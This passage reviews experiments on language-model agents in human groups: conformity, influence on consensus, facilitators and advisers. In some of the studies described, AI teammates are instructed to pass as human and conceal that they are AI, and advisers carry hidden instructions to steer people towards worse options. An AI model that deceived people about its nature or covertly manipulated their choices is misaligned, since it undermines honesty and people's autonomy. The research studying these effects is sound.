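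The agents' leaning matters less when the people are less divided. If five of the six people favour south, each of these agents votes for south 87 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for an agent with no leaning. Such an agent usually supports a clear majority but pushes a close vote towards the option it leans to. It resembles an informed member with a weak preference more than an untrained fish.

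Copies of one model also share their leaning, so adding more of them strengthens the same side. Using different models may help only partly, because De Marzo and colleagues found that models mostly leaned the same way on the 100 opinion pairs, with the strongest agreement within a model family. Testing each agent alone can miss biases that emerge in a group, since the groups studied by Flint and colleagues developed preferences that their members lacked.

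An agent may still be nearly uninformed on some questions. For example, a model probably has no leaning between two unnamed plots of land. But it may favour easy access over low cost, and so lean towards whichever site the briefing paper describes as easier to reach. A committee could test this conjecture by swapping the descriptions of the two sites.

### What is missing without people

All of these experiments measured how agents respond to other agents, and they may respond differently to people. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a version of Asch's line test in which models that were always right alone began to give wrong answers when told that others had given them. The models went along more often with "scientists" or "judges" than with "kids" or "chatbots". An agent might therefore defer more to a committee of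 doctors than the list experiments suggest.

Groups of agents can't stand in for groups of people either. Bin Tareaf also had models play a game in which players contribute to a shared pool. Eight of 11 models matched people's average contribution in the first round, but none did by the last round. The models he tested were small, and the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently, but someone would have to show that.

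These experiments don't measure how people respond to the agents, which determines how far a shared leaning can spread. If people give little weight to an agent's preference, two agents that lean north affect the clinic decision mainly through their own votes. But if people follow the apparent majority, as Centola's participants seemed to, the two agents could also change how the people vote.

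## Experiments with language models as members of human groups

Several experiments have put people and language-model agents in the same group, but they measured different things. Chen and colleagues measured what the whole group converged on. Most of the others measured how people talked, how they felt about the team or what each person could do afterwards, all of which can change without changing the group's decision. Two further experiments placed one person among several agents. They show how much the number of agents matters, but they included no human group for the agents to steer.

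### Describing a shape together

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 24 players looked at the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, software paired them at random, and each player wrote one English sentence describing the figure, with no right or wrong description. After both had written, they saw each other's sentences and a score for how similar the two were. The score set their pay, from a loss of 1 yuan to a gain of 2 yuan a round, so players earned more by describing the figure as others did.

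Some players were students at Chinese universities, and the rest were agents running Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open language model that can also process images. Agents held 0, 3, 8, 12 or 18 of the 24 places in each group. The students knew that any partner might be an AI, but not whether their own group contained any. The agents were told to earn as many points as they could and were not given a description to promote.

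To measure consensus, the researchers converted each sentence from the last round into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the similarity of every pair of sentences. A similarity of 1 means that the two sentences are identical.

| Agents in the group | Share of the group | Consensus strength | Change from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.695 | – |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.751 | +8% |
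| 8 | 33.3% | 0.534 | −23% |
| 12 | 50% | 0.594 | −15% |
| 18 | 75% | 0.725 | +4% |

Chen and colleagues explain this pattern by who adapts to whom. In the group with three agents, the agents moved further towards the students' original descriptions than the students moved towards the agents', although with so few agents this could easily be chance (p = 0.135). With eight or more agents, the students moved further. On this account, a few agents adapt to the people and help them agree, while a large majority of agents draws people towards its own descriptions. With numbers in between, neither side fully adapts and the group converges poorly.

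The recovery at 75 per cent partly reflects the measure. The group's 18 agents form 153 of its 276 possible pairs, while its six students form only 15. Even before anyone had met, the agents' descriptions of the figure were much more alike than the students'. A high average in this group could mean mainly that the agents agreed with one another.

### One group in each condition

Each of the table's five rows seems to describe a single group. The five conditions had 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 students, and agents would bring each to exactly one group of 24. Members of a group influence one another for 40 rounds, so their responses are not 24 independent tests of what agents do. Each condition therefore provides only one observation of the effect of the agents' share.

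The paper reports some very small p-values, including one below 0.001 for the drop when one-third of members were agents. It calculates them from variation among members, as if that measured variation among groups. They are evidence that these particular groups differed, but not that other groups with the same number of agents would differ in the same way. Two all-human groups might also converge to different degrees, and one such group is not enough to estimate by how much.

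An adjustment in the analysis adds to the problem. The researchers subtracted each member's own average similarity over the session and added back the average for the whole group. This leaves the group's score unchanged but shrinks the differences between members, so any test on the adjusted values will make a gap between two groups look more certain.

Three additional groups, each with eight agents and 16 students like the group that scored 0.534, give a rough idea of how far to trust the results. In one, the agents were told to imitate their partners, and consensus did not differ significantly from that score. In another, they were told to keep their own wording, and consensus was about 0.48. Three separate groups with eight agents running the same model thus converged poorly, so the drop is less likely to have been a fluke.

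The third additional group used a smaller version of the model and scored 0.725. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap of 0.19 to the smaller model's failure to keep its descriptions consistent. They may be right, but ordinary variation between groups could explain some of it. The gain from adding three agents to an all-human group was only about 0.06, so the claim that a few agents help people agree is the least secure of the main findings.

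### Whose words and whose ideas

A group can agree strongly on something that only some of its members introduced. To trace where the final wording came from, Chen and colleagues took the words that appeared in every one of the last five rounds. For each word, they counted how often agents and people used it in the three rounds after it first appeared, and adjusted for the size of each side:

agents' score = (agents' uses / agents' share) / (agents' uses / agents' share + people's uses / people's share)

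A score of 50 per cent means that agents and people used the word equally often relative to their numbers. When agents made up one-third of the group, the average score was 60.7 per cent, which means that each agent used these words about one and a half times as often as each person did. The paper describes this as agents contributing 60.7 per cent of the final words, but the score already corrects for there being fewer agents. For a single word with that score, agents would account for about 44 per cent of the early uses. The agents had more than their share of influence over the wording, though probably less than half of it.

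The researchers scored ideas in a similar way, after grouping sentences that mentioned similar objects and relations. When agents made up a third of the group, the score for ideas was about 36 per cent, or 0.6 times the score for words, so the people in that group supplied more than their share of the ideas. When agents made up half the group, the score for ideas exceeded the score for words, and at 75 per cent agents it reached the maximum of 100. If this order holds in other groups, a committee might start using an AI member's phrases well before it adopts the AI member's way of seeing the problem.

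The content also changed, from words such as "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with three agents to "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the group with 18. A separate language model rated how far each sentence compared the figure to something in the real world, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18. Scores for describing an action fell from 0.39 to zero. Two other models, used as a check, gave differences in the same direction. Chen and colleagues argue that geometric descriptions are harder for newcomers to adopt, but they base this on earlier research about conversation and did not add newcomers to the game.

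This comparison does not measure steering, because both groups contained agents. Each group also settled on its own way of describing a single figure, so another group with three agents might have seen a dancer where this one saw a rabbit. The shift from animals to geometry is probably too large to be explained by such variation, but one group is not enough to tell whether three agents changed which animal the students saw.

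### Persistence

Chen and colleagues then asked how the agents gained influence without a description to promote. They measured two tendencies in every player:

adoption = similarity of the new sentence to the partner's − similarity of the player's previous sentence to the partner's

persistence = similarity of the new sentence to the player's previous sentence

Suppose a student first writes "a sitting rabbit" and in the next round writes "a rabbit dancing", while her partner writes "a dancer". Her adoption is positive because she has moved towards her partner's sentence, and her persistence is below 1 because she has changed her own. In the formula as printed in the paper, the partner's sentence comes from the same round as her new one, so she could not have read it before writing hers. Adoption may therefore reflect movement towards what the group is currently writing more than copying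 from one partner.

Students adopted more than agents did in the first 20 rounds. Both groups became more persistent in the last 20, but the students' persistence rose by 0.143, against 0.059 for the agents. The agents had started close together and moved less than the students did. When the researchers traced who moved towards whom, they found no significant difference in influence between individual agents and individual people in any condition. The agents' advantage seems to have come from their shared starting point, which resembles the shared leanings in groups made up only of language models.

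Instructing agents to persist lowered consensus by 9.6 per cent compared with agents that had no such instruction, and raised the ratio of the agents' score for ideas to their score for words from 0.60 to 1.30. Chen and colleagues interpret the rise as greater influence over ideas. But the ratio can also rise because the agents' influence over wording falls, so it doesn't establish how much their influence grew overall. Agents told to imitate their partners had a ratio of 0.34 and did not significantly change how well the group agreed.

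Persistent agents therefore seem to have gained more influence over the consensus, but the consensus was weaker. A committee that has to choose might then deadlock, as happened in Stewart's voting game when both parties had immovable bots. The smaller model, whose descriptions did not stay consistent, had less influence over ideas (a ratio of 0.46), and Moscovici's accomplices also needed to be consistent to sway people.

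### Three agents among 24 members

The three agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment made up 12.5 per cent of their group. This share is slightly above the critical mass in the simplest naming game and in one of Wyse and Foxall's models, but half what planted members needed in Centola's experiment. The agents did not take over the group's choice of description. People led that choice, and the group became, if anything, slightly better at agreeing.

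This result doesn't contradict the models, because the agents were not a stubborn minority. They had no description to defend, and they appear to have moved further than the students did. They were more like Halloy's robots, which also responded to the group. Shirado and Christakis's bots are also a close comparison, since three of them in a network of 20 helped people coordinate without favouring any outcome. A test of the models at this share would need three agents that never changed their description.

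The eight persistent agents come closer to such a test. They made up a third of their group. In Centola's experiment, planted members who made up 31 per cent converted everyone else in about as many rounds, but in the tangram game the persistent agents left the group more divided. One possible reason is that Centola's participants earned money only for an exact match, whereas in the tangram game a sentence about a rabbit with triangular ears can earn something from both sides. The agents were also not fully committed, because their instructions allowed small adjustments. A committed third may fail to win over the rest when people can partly agree, but one group is weak evidence for that.

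Chen and colleagues did not test a group with the clinic committee's share of agents, 25 per cent. That share lies between those of the group that converged slightly better than people alone and the group that converged worst.

### Resistance to partners taken for AI

After the game, each student looked at nine exchanges from their own session, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Other things being equal, ratings were 0.46 points lower when the student thought the partner was an AI. Ratings rose by 0.23 points for each standard deviation closer the description was to the group's average. A description would therefore have to be about two standard deviations closer to that average to make up for seeming to come from an AI.

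In groups where agents made up no more than half the members, students were less willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took for AI. In the group with 75 per cent agents, they were 0.88 points more willing. Yet students in that group agreed less with their group's final description than students in the group with three agents did. Chen and colleagues conclude that people can conform to a consensus they don't much like once most of the group holds it.

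That conclusion is plausible but rests on very few people, since only six students were in the group where the gap reversed. The main analysis used 495 ratings, nine from each of the 55 students in the four mixed groups, and its error estimates do not account for similarity among one student's ratings. The guesses also came from the students, and someone who finds a description clumsy may both reject it and, for the same reason, guess that a machine wrote it. Showing people identical sentences randomly labelled as human or AI could separate the effect of the label from the effect of the writing.

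### Undisclosed AI in teams of three

People who don't know that a teammate is an AI can't discount what it says for coming from an AI. For *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) recruited 905 people online and put them in three-member text chats. Some teams were all human, some had one AI and some had two. The researchers didn't tell participants that a teammate might be an AI, and every team member appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

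Each person first did a task alone, then discussed it for ten minutes, then did it alone again. The tasks were ranking items for survival after a winter crash, judging a dilemma about a self-driving car, and inventing a film plot. Each AI teammate had either a supportive persona, which encouraged people and looked for agreement, or a contrarian one, which questioned whatever the team seemed to be settling on. Each AI checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted half the time, so it could send about a dozen messages in a discussion. It was instructed to write casually, make occasional small errors, and not reveal that it was an AI.

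Afterwards, participants correctly identified 30.8 per cent of the AI teammates as AI, but they also mistook 27.6 per cent of the human teammates for AI, so their guesses were almost useless for telling the two apart. If half of all teammates had been AI, only about 53 per cent of those identified as AI would have been AI.

This detection rate comes from short text chats with agents designed to pass as people. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which people worked in pairs with either a person or an AI. Only 56 of the participants with an AI partner did not believe it was an AI, so most seem to have known. A talking AI in a boardroom would also be hard to mistake for a human director.

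Yan and colleagues measured psychological safety by asking participants how safe they felt taking risks and raising problems in the team. Psychological safety was 0.67 standard deviations lower in teams of two people and a contrarian AI than in all-human teams, which would put a typical person in a team with the contrarian AI at about the 25th percentile of people in all-human teams. Supportive AI had no significant effect on psychological safety.

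Raters who didn't know which teams contained an AI also scored the discussions. Teams of two people and a supportive AI scored 0.59 standard deviations above all-human teams, and teams with a contrarian AI scored 0.86 below. The transcripts included the AI's own messages, so part of the difference may come from the quality of what the AI wrote rather than any change in the people. The statistical details also fit a sample of about 60 teams, which is roughly how many did any one task in the two conditions compared, so these effects may describe only one of the three tasks.

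People who had discussed the survival task with another person and a contrarian AI improved their individual performance by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human teams, and those who had discussed it with two supportive AIs improved by 0.62 more. The researchers found no reliable gains in the other tasks. A contrarian AI could make a team less comfortable while helping its members rank the items better, so a committee that judged an AI member by how pleasant its meetings felt might remove a useful one.

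The experiment also didn't measure a team decision, because each participant handed in an individual answer. The contrarian AI opposed whatever view was emerging instead of promoting an option chosen in advance. We can't tell from the results whether a team would have picked a different answer without the AI. In nearly half of the teams, only one member was human.

### Talk and belonging

Undisclosed AI teammates don't necessarily make people participate less. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) found no significant difference in how much people wrote, or how evenly members contributed, between all-human teams and teams with a supportive or contrarian AI. On a scale where 1 means perfectly equal participation, the typical team scored between 0.87 and 0.89 in every condition.

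An AI that talks more may steer a group's consensus. Nixon and colleagues (2026) compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team discussed a mountain-rescue dilemma by text for 18 minutes. The AI used a small Google model and the persona "Clever Lamarr". *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026), a commentary by a project-management consultant, reports that the AI wrote more than anyone else but added the least new information. Students in teams with the AI responded less to one another and reported less belonging and lower status than students in all-human teams. They felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat.

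Graffius points out that the AI took the place of a third student, so each person had only one other human to respond to. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of adding an AI with the effect of losing a person. The study also didn't vary how much the AI talked, so the AI's dominance may not be why students felt less valued. It had no strong measure of the quality of the teams' decisions.

RC Trust's *When AI joins a team, team dynamics change* found that brainstorming teams that gained an AI member felt less cohesive than teams that gained another person, but equally safe. Participants also identified less with the AI than with their human teammates. Together with Yan and colleagues' results, these findings suggest that people feel unsafe because of a hostile tone, while the visible presence of an AI can make a team feel less cohesive even when the AI is friendly.

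People can also pick up an AI's language and use it with one another. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl and colleagues, 2024) studied this effect in two randomised experiments. It could influence consensus because repetition within a group can strengthen a view, as Brauer, Judd and Gliner found. If a doctor on the clinic committee repeats an agent's phrase about "patient access", the others may treat it as independent support for the northern site because they heard it from a colleague, even if they would have discounted it coming from the agent.

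Changes in language are weak evidence of a change in decisions. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed the conversations of problem-solving teams that included a GPT-4 agent. Such an analysis can show who directs the talk, but not whether the team would have chosen differently without the agent. *Out of sync* (2026) studied people who worked with an AI teammate for five weeks and found that their wording, their ratings of the agent and their view of the team changed at different speeds. People may therefore sound more like an AI without coming to trust it, and a single session may miss effects that take weeks.

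### One person facing several agents

If two agents on a committee give the same argument, the second adds little information but makes the argument look more popular. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) isolated this effect in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*. They had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The arguments were the same whether one agent made them all or several took turns. Participants knew they were talking to AI.

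Three agents who disagreed with a participant shifted the participant's opinion 0.51 points towards their side on a six-point scale. A single agent making the same arguments shifted it 0.16 points away from its side, so the difference must come from the number of apparent speakers or from how the conversation felt. Participants who met several agents also reported more pressure to agree.

Five agents produced no further shift, and some participants moved away from them. Similarly, the pressure in Asch's experiment hardly grew beyond three opponents. The effect of three agents appeared for video games but not for self-driving cars, where the number of agents made no detectable difference (p = 0.916). With about 30 people in each condition, this experiment could have missed modest effects.

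Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, kept the number of agents at three and varied how many disagreed with the participant. The 127 participants rated a statement from −50 to +50, read four rounds of messages from the agents and updated their rating after each round. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant's starting view. In another, one agent opposed it and two supported it. In the third, opposition began with one agent and spread to the others in the last two rounds.

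Everyone did this once with a factual statement, such as whether koalas are bears, and once with a question of values, such as whether customers must always tip. The table shows the average movements implied by the paper's regression estimates. Net movement measures how far people shifted away from the side where they started, so a negative number means they became more attached to their own view.

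| Average movement, in points | All three oppose | One opposes, two support | Opposition spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question, in either direction | 31 | 24 | 18 |
| Factual question, net | 12 | 13 | 3 |
| Question of values, in either direction | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Question of values, net | 4 | −2 | −5 |

On factual questions, people moved more when all three agents opposed them than when one opposed them and two supported them, but their net movement towards the agents' side was no larger. Against three opponents, 46 per cent of people changed sides at least once, compared with 26 per cent against one, though this difference could be due to chance. One participant who faced three opponents recalled that all the AIs had agreed with them, so the opposition may not always have been clear to participants.

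Part of the difference in the table's first row is also noise. The second and third conditions were identical for the first two rounds, when one agent opposed and two supported, yet the regression estimates imply a gap of about 8 points between them after the first round. That is as large as the average gap between facing three opponents and facing one. Three opposing agents probably unsettled people's answers to factual questions, but the experiment can't measure the size of the effect precisely.

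The number of agents had no clear effect on questions of values, where people changed their views little in any condition. Choosing a clinic site involves both questions of fact, such as whether a site floods, and questions of values, such as how much weight to give bus passengers. If these results carry over, two agents would have more influence on what the committee believes about the sites than on what it wants from them.

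Lee and Lee's participants also rated agents as less trustworthy when all three opposed them than when the agents disagreed among themselves, and some suspected that the unanimous agents were following a script. Each participant faced the three agents alone, with nobody to compare suspicions with and no ally of the kind that helped Asch's students resist. Both experiments therefore probably put more pressure on participants than two agents could exert on six committee members who can talk among themselves.

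### Undecided people in a mixed group

None of these experiments tests whether undecided people would return control to the majority in a mixed group. Chen and colleagues' students come closest to being undecided, because they earned money for matching and had no reason to prefer one description. Their number fell from 24 to as few as six, but only because agents replaced them, so the effect of fewer undecided people can't be separated from the effect of more agents. The groups also had no majority with a preference of its own for the students to support.

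In a direct test, an experimenter could offer four people a small bonus if their committee chose the southern site, instruct three AI agents to argue for the northern site, and add zero, three or six people whose pay didn't depend on the choice. The experimenter would first need to measure how readily the agents give in. Repeating the test with people following the same instructions in place of the agents would show whether it matters that the stubborn minority is artificial.

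*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) describes an experiment that already uses part of this design. Groups of forecasters discuss each question, and a random half of the groups includes an AI agent that joins the conversation. Later events show which forecasts were right. However, the agent is meant to keep the group informed, not to act as a stubborn minority.

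The main obstacle may be the number of groups needed. Suppose agents raise the share of committees that choose the northern site from 60 to 75 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, an experimenter would need about 150 committees with agents and 150 without. With six people on each, that is 1,800 people, about twice as many as Yan and colleagues recruited. Testing each additional number of undecided members would require more people.

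## Experiments with AI as facilitator or private adviser

An AI facilitator or private adviser has no vote, so it can change a group's decision only by changing what the members think or say. Researchers can measure this steering directly in experiments with facilitators. They have mostly studied private advisers with one person at a time, so they have to infer the effect on a committee from individual results.

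### Dividing a donation

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked groups of three to divide real donations, totaling $7,200, among nine charities. Each group completed three rounds, with three different charities in each. In each round, members divided a budget on their own, discussed it by text for five minutes, then divided it again on their own. Groups that agreed more closely had more say in where the money went.

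The two studies had 879 participants, a few of whom took part twice. The first, with 68 groups, compared three language models as facilitators, all given the same short prompt. The second, with 225 groups, used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitation. One facilitator summarised what members had said. The other looked for problems, such as one person dominating or everyone agreeing without giving reasons, and mostly asked questions. Both had instructions not to introduce their own ideas. Every group went through all three conditions in random order.

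The table gives the average results of the second study, with agreement measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after | Change | Facilitator's words per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 88.7 | 95.9 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Summarising | 87.6 | 96.1 | 8.5 | 186 |
| Problem-spotting | 87.9 | 95.0 | 7.1 | 120 |

Neither facilitator significantly improved agreement, but there was little room to improve it because the median score after discussion was 100 even without a facilitator. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could help a group that seriously disagrees.

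The facilitators did change where some of the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Three charities shared each budget, so the average share was a third, and the 5.5-point drop was about a sixth of that. If every group had counted equally, the two shifts together would have cost the charity about $65 of the $6,281 donated in the second study.

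This is steering in the full sense, and it was measured across many more groups than in Chen and colleagues' tangram game, which had one group per condition. About 75 different groups discussed the Global Fund for Women in each condition, each only once. But Parisi and colleagues designed the study to test agreement and describe the steering analysis as exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators allow 18 comparisons, of which about one would look significant by chance at the usual threshold.

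The reported p-values for this charity are below 0.001, low enough to remain significant after correction for 18 comparisons if the test counted each group once. But members of a group usually ended with almost the same split, so if the test counted them as three independent results, a p-value of 0.001 should be about 0.06. Confirming that facilitators moved money away from this charity would take a repeat experiment that names the charity in advance.

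The evidence from the first study is weaker still, because every group in it had a facilitator. Its groups with a Gemini facilitator gave more to an animal welfare charity than the groups without a facilitator in the second study, but the researchers recruited the two studies' participants separately.

### How a summary might move a group

Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators shift decisions by repeating what members propose. When a facilitator summarises the discussion, an unusual split that one person mentioned in passing becomes one of the group's options. It can then act as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgements towards itself. On the clinic committee, one member might wonder aloud about dividing the clinic between both sites, and the facilitator would make this a third option by listing "north, south or a split".

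A transcript from the first study shows how this could happen. Three people were dividing money between two animal charities and one for orphans. One had given the animal charities 40 per cent each and the orphans 20. Another had given the orphans nothing, but added that they could "definitely change". The facilitator repeated both splits, and nine seconds later the first person offered to raise the animal charities to 50 per cent each. The facilitator then asked each member to consent to that split and announced a unanimous decision to give the orphans nothing.

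The group might have reached the same outcome anyway, since all three members preferred animals. The researchers also picked the transcript as an illustration, so it can't show how often this happens.

Another transcript shows a different risk, that a summary can be wrong. A GPT-5 mini facilitator kept averaging three members' proposals. One member asked for "40-40-20" and added that the 20 was for the rainforest charity, but the facilitator gave the rainforest 40. As a result, it proposed an average of 45 per cent for aid to Sudan instead of 52. Time ran out four seconds later, before anyone could accept or correct the proposal.

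The second study fits the anchoring explanation less well than it seems to. If summaries cause the effect, the summarising facilitator should have moved the money more. Instead, the problem-spotting facilitator moved it more (5.5 points against 3.8), though it wrote a third fewer words and used most of its messages to ask questions. That gap could easily be chance, and questions can also repeat a proposal. A direct test would have the facilitator restate one member's proposal, chosen at random, and measure whether the group moves towards it.

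No group in either study had a human facilitator. A person summarising the same discussions might have repeated the same outlying proposals, so the experiment is evidence about facilitation, not AI specifically. It also can't show that the groups decided badly, because there was no correct split.

Participants misjudged the facilitator's effect. Most preferred having one, often because they thought it included everybody. But they sent slightly fewer messages with a facilitator (14 per round, compared with 15 without), and participation became no more equal. Right after each round, they rated how well the group had heard them at 4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 with none.

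### Facts that only one member knows

A facilitator could also improve a decision by getting people to say what they know. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, first released in 2025, using a task that groups usually get wrong. They asked 281 groups of five to pick one of three imaginary cities to host a sporting event. Each city was described by ten facts. With good facts counted as plus one and bad facts as minus one, the cities scored 6, 2 and 0. But each member saw only some of the facts, chosen so that the second-best city looked best to everyone. Members could find the best city only by pooling what they knew, a setup psychologists call a hidden profile.

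Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message encouraging them to share information. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth human participant or the language model GPT-4o. Both kinds of facilitator had the same core instructions, to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities. The AI sent the group a message every 90 seconds.

Groups with the AI shared more information, mainly because their least active members took part more. But neither the AI nor the human facilitator had a significant effect on which city groups chose. Alsobay and colleagues conclude that the extra sharing was substantial but not enough to change the choice. The scoreboard of pros and cons may have worked against the best city. If members still mostly mentioned facts that several of them already knew, the tally would have favoured the city they already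 preferred. This is a guess about the mechanism, which the experiment did not isolate.

About 70 groups received each kind of help, too few to detect modest improvements. For example, if one in five unassisted groups had found the best city, the experiment would have reliably detected an improvement only if help raised that share to at least about two in five.

These results are compatible with the shifts in the charity experiment. An influence of a few percentage points immediately changes how a group divides money, but it changes which city a group chooses only when the group is close to undecided. Choosing between two clinic sites is more like choosing a city than dividing money. The facilitator would matter most if the committee were almost evenly split, or if it got a quiet member to speak and that member revealed that the southern site floods.

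### Statements and messages that AI writes

Some AI systems write a group's position. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It takes members' written opinions on a political question, drafts a statement they might all accept and revises it using their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. An analysis of the texts found that the successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority.

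That is encouraging, because a drafter that wrote up the majority's view could leave out the minority's. But the weight a statement gives each side doesn't show whether the drafter steered the group. Two statements can both mention the minority's objection, one as a condition and the other as a regret, and lead to different decisions. The charity experiment suggests that people's liking for a statement doesn't show steering either. Measuring steering would require giving the same opinions to different drafters and comparing where the groups end up.

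An AI can also mediate between members without addressing the group, by polishing what each of them writes. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the writer's meaning, but the edited posts still tended to lean further in one direction than the originals, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The researchers measured this with automated classifiers that scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

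A model's stated opinion doesn't reliably predict how it will edit other people's posts. The correlation between the two was moderate (0.41). The models spoke favourably of atheism when asked directly but tended to shift posts against it when editing.

The claim about collective opinion comes from a mathematical model, not from measured groups. In it, people repeatedly average their own starting view with the messages they receive:

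new view = λ × starting view + (1 − λ) × average message received

Here λ is how stubborn a person is. The AI alters each message on the way, pulling it towards a fixed point ν:

message received = m × sender's view + (1 − m) × ν

The editing gets lighter as m approaches 1. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who talks to everybody and never changes position. It therefore resembles a committed member, except that nobody can see it or argue with it.

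Suppose every member of the clinic committee starts at 0.5, halfway between south (0) and north (1), and uses a writing assistant that moves each message a tenth of the way towards north, so that one edit turns 0.5 into 0.55. If members give their starting view a weight λ of 0.1, the committee eventually settles at 0.74, nearly five times as far from the middle as a single edit would move it. With a weight of 0.3 it settles at 0.59, and with a weight of 0.5 at about 0.545, slightly less than the effect of one edit. In this example, discussion amplifies the bias only when λ is below about 0.47.

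How far a slight tilt in wording spreads thus depends on how stubborn people are and how long they keep exchanging messages. A committee that talks face to face would also hear plenty that no assistant had edited. The experiment shows that the tilt exists in the texts. To test whether it changes group decisions, researchers would still have to give real groups edited and unedited messages and compare what they decide.

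The tilt can also come from an instruction that nobody intended as a political choice. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied a feature on the social network X in which the chatbot Grok explains posts. The explanations were more likely to support pro-life posts than pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced this to one of X's guidelines for the model.

### An adviser with an assigned lean

A private adviser can sway one member of a group before the others hear anything. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured how far experts follow such an adviser when there is no right answer. They recruited 50 professional analysts who specialise in estimating cause and effect. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from an imaginary farming cooperative. They had to estimate whether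 an advice service for farms was working and recommend expanding or ending it.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices in the analysis on which competent analysts could differ: whether to measure output per hectare or per unit of cost, which of two statistical comparisons to use, whether to cover all the farms or only the enrolled ones, and whether large farms should count for more. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent argued for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and had instructions to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

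On the four analytical choices, analysts picked an option 86 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and 14 per cent when it didn't. The coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so the agreement can't come from the agent and the analyst having seen the same merits in an option.

That figure describes analysts who mostly had no position to give up. The agent stated its preference first in 77 per cent of the decisions, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. In 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less. Many of them were uninformed members in the technical sense used for the fish.

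A committee whose members already have opinions is more like the cases where an analyst had taken a side and the agent then disagreed. Analysts switched in 60 per cent of these cases, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed with them, so prior opinions helped them resist the agent, but not much.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and uncertain. The agent's lean on that question raised the chance of the matching recommendation by 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, which implies a plausible range from about −1 to 35 points. But the four earlier choices also affected the estimate on which the recommendation was based. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on those four choices alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. An adviser may therefore have more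 influence when members are deciding how to compare the clinic sites than when they are choosing one.

The analysts showed little sign of recognising the influence. Over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any explanation. This last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone asked to justify a statistical method will normally talk about the method rather than where the idea came from.

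Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started but before collecting most of the data. They used a single task with invented data and told the agent to take sides. An agent without such instructions also has leanings. In a check that KIberblick describes, an agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs.

Working without the agent also had drawbacks. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

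### Harmful and helpful influence

Since both options were defensible, following Anthropic's agent did the analysts no measurable harm. In another 2026 experiment, Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers about financial and emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote an option designed to be worse. These advisers raised the share of people preferring that option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). At least three-quarters of participants still called those advisers helpful.

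Ordinary AI systems have no such instruction, and there is some evidence that their influence is closer to that of a good discussion. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading language models. They compared the changes in opinion with those from four Deliberative Polls, where ordinary citizens hear balanced panels of experts and talk to people who disagree with them. The models changed people's opinions substantially, and tended to move them in the same direction as deliberation had.

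Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the influence is broadly good for people's understanding. A well-run deliberation is a reasonable standard, since participants hear facts and objections they would otherwise miss. But as Hewitt and colleagues point out, people can reach similar opinions for different reasons. A model that simply repeated what informed people usually conclude could produce the same shifts without improving anyone's understanding of the question. A model could also push the wrong way on some of the 65 proposals even though the association across all of them is positive.

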